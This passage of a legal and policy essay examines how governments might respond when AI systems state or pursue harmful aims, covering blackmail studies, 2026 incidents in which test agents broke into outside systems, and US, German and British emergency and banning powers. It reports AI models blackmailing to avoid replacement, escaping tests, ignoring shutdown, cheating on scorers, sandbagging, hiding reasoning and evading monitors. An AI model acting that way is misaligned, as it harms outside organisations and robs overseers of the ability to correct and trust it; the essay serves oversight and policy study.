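Conversely, a model with an unobjectionable aim may do something harmful to achieve it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model told to promote American competitiveness read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

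Nobody could have predicted blackmail from the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The models' written reasoning was more revealing, since several of them noted that blackmail was unethical and then chose it anyway. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

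Researchers have also compared the values models state with the actions they choose. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them pick actions in situations where those values applied. In tests using about 14,800 actions across 12 cultures, the models' choices did not reliably match their stated values, and the match varied considerably between models. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, where nobody was running a test. The agents' posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and the match got worse as they interacted more.

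Leading models work through a problem in text before they answer, and that text is the closest thing monitors have to a view of a model's plans. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team added a hint at the answer to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

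A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint does not rule out reading a model's intentions from what it writes. A model planning a long series of actions probably has more need to write out the steps. The incidents of July 2026 are the best evidence so far on this point, since the models wrote down a great deal.

### The incidents of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most ran on an unreleased research model. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which they had to break into a piece of software to find a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.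 These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

No agent is known to have announced that it wanted to harm Hugging Face or anybody else. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR found in about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, they most often explained the attack as a way to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

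The agents did state intentions in their reasoning, but about particular steps. One wrote that using Hugging Face in this way was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it wanted the solution. Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took for authorisation. Others declined throughout, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". An investigator who asked a few of these agents about their aims could have formed very different impressions, depending on which ones they chose.

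A monitor that looked for plans to break rules would have worked better than one that looked for hostility to people. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely, so the system might do less well on the next one. People also had chances to step in. One team noticed the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

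OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but kept going. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

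Anthropic saw "no evidence" in these runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It is judging its own product, but the account fits the published details. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more of the blame on the models, citing a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic calls the second fault recklessness, and a lawyer probably would too.

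Anthropic then tested where the recklessness might come from by training a model of its large Opus class on 80 exercises on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and offered advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before that training did nothing so serious, and neither did several models that Anthropic sells. The dangerous model's aim was to get high scores, which nobody would think to ban, so a regulator could have learned more from its training record than from asking about its aim.

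### Training a model to keep quiet

If a model writes that humanity should end, its developer will want it to stop saying so. The quickest way is to penalise such sentences in training, but this can remove the sentences without changing the model's other behaviour.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Some of the cheating stopped, but much continued, and the model no longer wrote about it, so the researchers lost their best means of detecting it.

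Something similar may have partly happened with the repaired trivia models, because the corrective training changed what they said about themselves far more than how they answered provocative prompts. This need not be deliberate concealment, since a choice between two options may be easier to retrain than open-ended text. The result is equally misleading whether or not the model intends it.

For this reason developers generally try not to train on a model's written reasoning at all, but they can do it by accident. Anthropic found this spring that software errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do this. It froze changes to its training exercises for about a month while it rebuilt the system. The company also describes a reward meant to encourage honesty, which a model learned to exploit by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview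 after finding this and similar habits.

The newest models make the problem worse. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) summarises OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. In July the agents mostly wrote their plans down, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they experimented with falsifying their own records. Later models may leave investigators less evidence.

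Lawmakers should be careful about punishing a developer because its model has said something alarming. A company can easily teach a model to avoid incriminating words, perhaps without meaning to. A better rule would require developers to keep transcripts of such statements, report them and show that they had looked for the cause.

Current reporting rules would miss much of this. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists what developers would have to report under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitors. Stating a harmful aim is not on the list, which is reasonable. But the duty applies only to events outside structured testing, and the July incidents began in tests. A court would have to decide whether they still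 counted as tests once the agents reached another company's servers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European law requires a provider to report serious incidents only once it has put the model on the market, and OpenAI never sold the research model.

### Whether a model's statement is speech

If a US government restricted a model for what it had said, the developer might invoke the First Amendment. In the best-known ruling on chatbot output, from May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of the chatbots and killed himself. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output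 was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court will review her reasoning.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a similar doubt in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, asking whether a company is still expressing itself if it hands decisions about content to an AI tool. In the Anthropic case, Judge Katsas treated Anthropic's training of Claude as something a company does to its product, though he was interpreting a procurement law, not the Constitution.

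A developer that claimed a model's threat as its own protected speech would be adopting the threat. It would do better to argue, as Character Technologies did, that readers have a right to the output. That is a serious argument against a law forbidding models to write hostile sentences, since such a law would stop a novelist from using a model to draft a villain. It is a much weaker argument against an order to inspect a model because it wrote such a sentence. Prosecutors can already use a defendant's words as evidence under *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, and it is hard to see why a model's words should have more protection.

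The incitement test from *Brandenburg* does not fit models well, because it depends partly on the speaker's purpose and the law does not recognise a model as having one. A court would have to look at the developer's or user's purpose instead, and they may not have known what the model would write.

### Who bears the cost

A government that silences a person by mistake takes a freedom from that person. Mistakenly restricting a model instead harms its developer and customers who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that has built the model into its record-keeping. The losses can be large. OpenAI still had its biggest planned training run of this kind on hold in late August, and reported significant costs and research delays.

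Such losses are mostly recoverable, though, because a developer can store a model's weights and switch it back on unchanged, whereas a prisoner can't get back a year spent in prison. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for restricting a model than for restricting a person or a political party, at least for a short time. It applies less well to a small one-product company, which could go bankrupt during a long investigation.

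Some philosophers would count the model itself among those affected. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and that companies should prepare for it. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, by contrast, wants developers to avoid building systems that even seem conscious.

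The disagreement matters most for statements about shutdown. When a model writes that it does not want to be switched off, a safety engineer sees a dangerous aim, while someone who thinks models may have interests might see a plea. The statement alone cannot show which reading is right, because a model trained on human writing would produce it in either case.

Even so, both sides could often accept storing a model's weights instead of deleting them, which protects whatever interests the model has and preserves the evidence. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of its research model. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead require the destruction of any superintelligence. Destruction would be safer if such a system could escape from storage, and its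 possible interest in survival would matter little compared with the danger to everyone else.

### What a stated aim should trigger

A harmful aim in a model's output is a reason to investigate, almost regardless of its origin. The developer should save the full transcript, including the written reasoning, and find out who set the goal. It should then run the model many times without the original prompt and in varied settings, because Dubiński and colleagues found harmful answers that appeared only with particular cues. It should also read transcripts of the model's tool use. For ChaosGPT, the inquiry would have ended once the developer found out who set the goal, because the user's instructions were on the screen.

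If the model can do serious damage, it makes sense to limit access while the investigation continues. A chatbot without tools can stay available until the results are in, but an agent with access to the internet or to other companies' systems should lose that access immediately. OpenAI now has a similar rule for misaligned or dangerous actions. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to justify continuing. A similar rule for stated aims would produce more false alarms, since models write alarming things far more often than they do them.

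A single statement of a harmful aim is not enough reason to withdraw a model. A developer should withdraw the model if it keeps stating the aim unprompted and has the means to pursue it, if it has acted on the aim, or if retraining removes the statement but tests still find the harmful behaviour. A model that has acted dangerously without stating any aim, as in July, should also be withdrawn.

Withdrawing a model depends on whoever holds its weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep running a copy or fine-tune it to say or do almost anything. OpenAI expects open models to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. For those models, the investigation has to happen before release.

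## Whether harm must be imminent before the state may act

Harm may occur before officials finish investigating a model or its developer. Laws that allow the state to act earlier often require the harm to be imminent. Lawyers use "imminent" in at least three senses, and each would let a state act on a different kind of declared aim.

### Three meanings of one word

In the strictest sense, harm is imminent when it is about to happen. On the night of 29 December 1837, a force from British Canada crossed the Niagara River, seized the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels, and sent it burning towards the falls. One American died. In 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, told the British envoy that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and asked why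 the raiders could not have waited for daylight. Lord Ashburton, Britain's negotiator, accepted the principle in 1842 but argued that the raid had satisfied it. The Nuremberg tribunal used Webster's words in 1946 when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

Hardly any declared aim would meet Webster's standard. A company that plans to build superintelligence by 2028 leaves others time to deliberate. The standard might cover someone who announces that tonight they will publish the weights of a model known to give working instructions for making a pathogen.

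Under *Brandenburg*, the state may punish speech as incitement only if the speaker is trying to bring about imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The Supreme Court has applied this test strictly. In 1973 it reversed the conviction of Gregory Hess, an antiwar protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he had at most urged lawbreaking at some indefinite time. In 1982 it protected a speech in which the civil rights leader Charles Evers warned that people who broke a boycott would have their necks broken. Any violence came weeks or months later.

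An imminence test would let the state act against a speaker who urged a crowd to burn down a data centre that evening, but not against a developer that merely announces its own plans, however dangerous they are.

A third sense of imminence concerns the last chance to prevent the harm. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against non-state armed groups. Because terrorists do not visibly mass troops on a border, he treated immediacy as only one factor in deciding whether an attack is imminent, along with its probability, its likely scale, whether it would continue a pattern of attacks, and whether there will be another opportunity to stop it with less harm to bystanders. A state need not know where the attack will happen if it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Britain's attorney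 general endorsed these factors in 2017.

Of the three senses of imminence, this one covers the most declared aims. If a company says that next spring it will let a system redesign itself without supervision, it is not about to hurt anyone, but officials might be unable to stop the system afterwards. The aim has to involve a step like this, so a general hope of reaching superintelligence one day does not qualify. Germany's potentiality requirement is looser still, since the court considers whether a party could succeed, not whether there will be another chance to ban it. The drawback of Bethlehem's approach is that a government can call a distant attack imminent because it would be terrible.

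### The FRONTIER Act

Two US proposals make imminence a condition for state action. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the first, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

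The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of several ways. It might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that is not publicly available. It might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

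The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" and "impending" describe the risk, not the harm. A cracked dam is a present risk in a dry summer, even if it is unlikely to burst before the spring. Read literally, the definition adds very little, and the secretary could act long before Webster would have allowed it. A court might insist on more, because judges usually assume that Congress meant every word to have some effect. But the bill also lets the secretary skip advance warning when the risk is too imminent to allow it, which implies that some imminent risks leave time for a warning.

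The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. Once the order is in force, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but also chooses the hearing officer. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the secretary cannot issue another one against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

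A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Only the federal district court in Washington can review it, and only for serious legal faults such as arbitrariness. No court can review a provisional order before a final one is issued, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. So a company could be shut down for about six weeks before a judge assessed the evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

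A declared aim could not trigger an order by itself. The bill covers only developers that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, so it does not cover a start-up with an alarming charter and no training run. Once a company is covered, its stated plans could still help the secretary show that a harm is foreseeable.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains how the secretary would learn of a danger. The largest developers would have to employ a licensed outside auditor, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, observes that three of the four kinds of incident, including any loss of control of a model, require no harm. It objects that the government would learn a lot but could still act only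 on large events.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act became public on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

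Outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

The figures in Anthropic's draft are the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, and both match a threshold in California law. The important difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the secretary stops the model and the developer challenges the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the model keeps running until a judge agrees to stop it.

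*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces comments by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who describes further hurdles to a suspension. On his reading, the head of the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would owe that explanation no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but Calvin found no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

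### Too late or too easy to abuse

Critics object that proposals like these would let the government act only when it is nearly too late. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that under Anthropic's draft, officials could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the laboratories recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion.

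Both proposals require only a risk of harm on that scale, so a small incident could justify an order if it showed that the next one might be far worse. But under Anthropic's draft, an official would have to persuade a judge of that risk using an incident in which nobody died. Calvin thinks the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does, partly because it would limit state courts' power to halt a model. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have already asked a court to forbid further testing of its advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

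The main argument for a high bar is that a president could use a low one against a company he dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but thinks emergency powers are among the easiest to abuse. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, makes the same point but accepts that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

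The obvious example is the export restrictions of June 2026, which legally targeted foreign access to two Anthropic models but led the company to block everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had in effect shut the models down "without any public explanation". According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long as that shutdown without a judge's approval, though the secretary would have to give reasons to the developer and, within three days, to Congress.

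Neither proposal would reliably prevent a repeat, because a strict definition of imminence cannot stop an official who uses another law. The FRONTIER Act bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could rely on a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreigners or distrust of a supplier. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls either.

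Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) also lists more direct protections against abuse. One would require the agency to treat all models of equivalent capability alike. Another would let the agency stop a model immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Either would limit a vindictive official without making everyone wait until disaster is close. The second would also meet thezvi's demand that the government take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later.

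Cimino compares the draft to existing laws on dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a danger is imminent if it could be expected to cause death or serious injury immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement procedure could remove it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a risk is imminent if the injury is likely to happen before a final rule could prevent it. An emergency therefore begins earlier when the ordinary procedure is slower. This definition would suit AI better than "present or impending", because a judge could compare how soon the harm is expected with how long the ordinary procedure takes.

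Anthropic has since asked for broader government powers than its draft contained. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported four days after the leak that the company would change the text. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that, in a letter dated the day before the leak, the company said officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk". Amodei went further on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants the law to let officials block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards. Such a rule would not need to require that harm be imminent.

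LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. The bill will expire when the present Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking it, perhaps without Obernolte, and adding audit and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which improves the prospects of a stricter bill, although Trump would still have to sign it.

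### Weighing gravity against improbability

The formula the Supreme Court adopted in *Dennis*, which discounts the gravity of a harm by its improbability, could replace a separate requirement of imminence. Suppose two developers declare that they will build superintelligence, and both will certainly try. A large laboratory has a 50% chance of succeeding and a start-up has a 1% chance. If either succeeds, there is a 10% chance that its system will kill a million people. The risk of that outcome is then 5% for the laboratory and 0.1% for the start-up. Their declared aims are identical, so the difference in risk comes entirely from their ability to achieve them.

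The expected number of deaths is 50,000 for the laboratory and 1,000 for the start-up. To compare these with the cost of a halt, a regulator must put a dollar value on them. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million. If we use $10 million for simplicity, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $500 billion for the laboratory and $10 billion for the start-up. Suppose that halting either developer for a year costs $20 billion in lost income and delayed benefits, and gives it time to remove any danger. Under the formula, halting the laboratory is justified but halting the start-up is not. The break-even point is a 0.2% risk of a million deaths.

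Most halts under this rule would be wrongful, in the sense that nothing bad would have happened without them. If officials halted 100 laboratories that each posed a 5% risk of disaster, the 95 unnecessary halts would cost $1.9 trillion, and the other five would prevent losses of $50 trillion. Halting 1,000 start-ups that each posed a 0.1% risk would cost $20 trillion and prevent one disaster costing $10 trillion.

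Officials can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a three-month test would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, and would cost almost nothing. If the system is dangerous, there is a one in ten chance that the harm occurs before the results arrive. If the test finds a danger, officials complete a year-long halt. A three-month halt costs $5 billion. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, counting both deaths and halts.

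| Choice | Start-up (0.1% risk) | Laboratory (5% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| Halt for a year | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Test for three months without a halt | $1 billion | $51 billion |
| Halt for three months while testing | $5 billion | $6 billion |

For the start-up, the best choice is to test while work continues. For the laboratory, a short halt during the test is much better than either a year-long halt or waiting. This supports provisional orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, which are short and meant to give officials time to find out more. Imminence matters to the calculation because it affects the chance that the danger strikes during the test. If that chance fell from one in ten to one in 200, testing the laboratory's system without a halt would cost about $3.5 billion and become the best choice.

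The value of waiting depends on the evidence it produces. If the test missed half of all dangerous systems, testing with a short halt would leave the laboratory with an expected loss of about $255 billion, and a full year's halt would again be the cheapest choice. Tests could realistically miss dangerous systems in the laboratory case, since GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. For the start-up, testing without a halt would remain the best choice even with the worse test.

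The calculation breaks down when the stakes are larger. If the feared outcome is the death of all eight billion people, the break-even risk for a year's halt falls from 0.2% to one in four million. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of catastrophe that precisely. A hobbyist with one graphics card or a professor who teaches algorithms might plausibly pose a greater risk than that. Under the formula, the state should then halt everybody, and any declared aim would be more than enough to justify a halt.

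The same reasoning can also justify letting the laboratory continue. About 60 million people die every year. If there is a 1% chance that the laboratory's system would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in an expected 60,000 deaths, more than the 50,000 the halt would be expected to prevent if the feared disaster would kill a million people. Anyone allowed to assume a very large number on one side can get the answer they want, and the numbers that affect the result most have the least evidence behind them.

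The thresholds in the two proposals avoid this problem, perhaps by accident. A threshold of 50 deaths treats 51 deaths and human extinction alike, so an official cannot make up for a negligible probability by imagining a worse disaster. The official has to show that the risk is foreseeable and, under the FRONTIER Act, material. Germany's potentiality requirement similarly applies however dreadful a party's aims are. Elsewhere, the FRONTIER Act uses a formula like the one in *Dennis*. Auditors must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude" of each, and would face the same difficulty when the stakes are very large.

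### Signs that the last chance is near

Governments have made false or doubtful claims that time was running out. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and argued that it had to strike before Iraq loaded the fuel, because a later attack would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Outsiders could check roughly when the fuel would go in, so there was better evidence for this deadline than for most. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret on a larger scale, and some historians think the raid encouraged it to do so. Israel may have been right that this was the last chance to bomb the reactor safely, but Iraq could still be stopped later, and inspectors dismantled its weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

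The case for invading Iraq in 2003 was weaker. President George W. Bush had argued that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. But UN inspectors were already in the country and had asked for a few more months. Waiting would have done little harm and, as it turned out, would probably have shown that Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

The clearest sign of imminent harm from AI would be an approaching step that nobody can reverse. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is one such step, since a court cannot recall the copies. A model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control would be another. Officials can usually still stop a training run in a known data centre a week later, so the announcement of one is not an emergency by itself.

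A second sign would be that the danger is developing faster than the procedure for stopping it. In September, according to CNA, Amodei warned that cooperating AI agents might be able to seize the whole internet in six months to a year. This is one executive's forecast, and he also wants rivals to slow down. If he is right, there is enough time for a court order but perhaps not for a new law, since Congress has not yet passed a federal law on AI safety. Whether this is an emergency therefore depends on whether people need a court order or a new law.

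Officials should also look at whether the means of stopping a system still work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a shutdown command and that people had to intervene to stop it. Because they succeeded, the incident is evidence that people's ability to stop these systems is shrinking, but not that it is gone. An escape that people failed to end for weeks, or a shutdown that needed outside help, would be much stronger evidence.

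The share of AI research that AI systems do without people is harder to interpret, but it may matter most. If each model helps to build the next, a much more capable successor could follow a worrying test result in less than the 45 days that a provisional order lasts. Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones would give officials a fixed period in which to act, and so reduce the need for emergency powers.

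Declared aims are useful to regulators mainly for timing. Regulators can use OpenAI's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 to estimate roughly when they might lose the chance to step in, but the company could miss that date or redefine the goal. They could use the date to decide when to inspect, and then rely on the findings.

Anyone who argues that this is the state's last chance to act should have to name the step that officials will be unable to prevent or reverse, say when they expect it, and explain why a less burdensome measure would not work later. If the date passes and officials could still intervene, the order should end unless they have new evidence. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this standard. It requires the secretary to make a new finding every 90 days, based on the facts at that time, but not to say what would be lost by waiting.

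## Applying the law on banned organisations to an AI company

German and British ministers can ban a group for its aims or activities without showing that this is the last chance to stop it. Parliaments gave them these powers with extremists and terrorists in mind, but a company is also an organisation, and the German government tried to ban one in 2024.

### Powers that could reach a company

Article 9(2) of the Basic Law prohibits associations whose aims or activities break the criminal law, and associations directed against the constitutional order or international understanding. Under the Associations Act of 1964, the prohibition takes effect when an interior minister orders the association dissolved. The minister can also confiscate its property, forbid its symbols and stop its members from founding a replacement.

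Section 17 of the Act extends this to limited companies and most other commercial companies, but on narrower grounds. A minister can ban a motorcycle club, but not a limited company, for drug dealing alone. The company must be directed against the constitutional order or international understanding, or break one of a short list of laws, such as those against treason, terrorism and inciting hatred. A ban on an association can also cover a company that belongs to it or replaces it. The ground most likely to matter for an AI developer is the constitutional order, which here means human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

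In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 lets the home secretary proscribe, or ban, an organisation and make membership illegal if she believes that it is concerned in terrorism. Both houses of Parliament must approve the order. The Act defines an organisation as any association or combination of persons, which seems wide enough to include a company. Terrorism covers the use or threat of serious violence, serious damage to property or serious disruption of an electronic system, among other things. The person responsible must also intend both to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

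A group that set its AI agents to attack power stations until a government handed control to a machine would meet this definition. A company that announced a plan to build superintelligence would not, because the plan isn't meant to intimidate anyone. OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems in July, but that would not meet the definition either, because they did it to cheat on a test rather than to advance an ideological cause.

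Proscription would be harsh for a company with ordinary customers. Anyone who belongs to a proscribed organisation or invites support for it can go to prison for up to 14 years. Under the Act, action for the benefit of such an organisation also counts as action for the purposes of terrorism, so a customer who kept paying for its chatbot might be committing a terrorist funding offence.

The United States has no general power to ban domestic organisations. Congress tried to outlaw the Communist Party by name in 1954, but officials hardly used the law, and a federal judge in Arizona held it unconstitutional in 1973.

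American courts can dissolve a company, though, because companies exist by charter from a state. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke a charter that a company has abused. New York's attorney general can seek to dissolve a corporation that persistently does business fraudulently or illegally. Letitia James tried this in 2020 against the National Rifle Association, the gun lobby, accusing its executives of spending its money on themselves. In 2022 Justice Joel Cohen let much of her case continue but threw out the claim for dissolution, which he called the "corporate death penalty". He reasoned that the alleged harm fell mainly on the association's own members and donors, and that milder remedies could deal with it.

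Sanders and Casar use the same phrase in their bill to ban superintelligence. According to MeriTalk (2026), the penalty would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. A declared aim alone could not trigger it. Congress also could not dissolve a named company to punish it for its aims, because the Constitution forbids laws that punish particular people without a trial. Congress has more freedom if its purpose is protection. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred the Russian company Kaspersky by name from federal computer systems, because the judges regarded it as a security measure.

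### The Compact magazine company

Compact is a far-right German magazine with a monthly print run of 40,000 and a YouTube channel whose videos draw up to 460,000 views. Its publisher is a limited company headed by the magazine's editor-in-chief, Jürgen Elsässer. In June 2024 the federal interior ministry ordered the company to dissolve, without a prior hearing, for opposing the constitutional order. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), the Federal Administrative Court, annulled the ban a year later.

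The judges accepted most of the ministry's legal argument. They held that a media company can fall under the Associations Act, and that its lawful articles can be evidence of its aims. They gave little weight to the company's charter, which described its business as publishing and related events, because organisations usually try to hide unconstitutional aims. They looked instead at what its leaders published and said. The ministry also had transcripts of tapped phone calls.

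The strongest evidence concerned "remigration", a plan by the Austrian activist Martin Sellner to press German citizens of immigrant descent to leave if they had not assimilated. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht found that the plan violated human dignity and democracy because it made these people second-class citizens. The judges attributed the plan to Compact because the magazine had given Sellner a great deal of space for years without ever distancing itself. The court said the magazine had also called him "our hero". Elsässer's control of the company was easy to establish, since he described himself at the hearing as a "dictator".

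Elsässer had also written in 2023 that Compact's goal was to overthrow the regime. The judges took this as proof that the company had a political agenda and was more than a publisher. But they were not certain that Elsässer and his colleagues wanted to abolish parliamentary democracy, because some of their statements could also be read as exaggerated criticism of those in power. When a statement has several possible meanings, German judges must assume the meaning that freedom of opinion protects. This rule would probably protect an AI executive who promised to "build a god".

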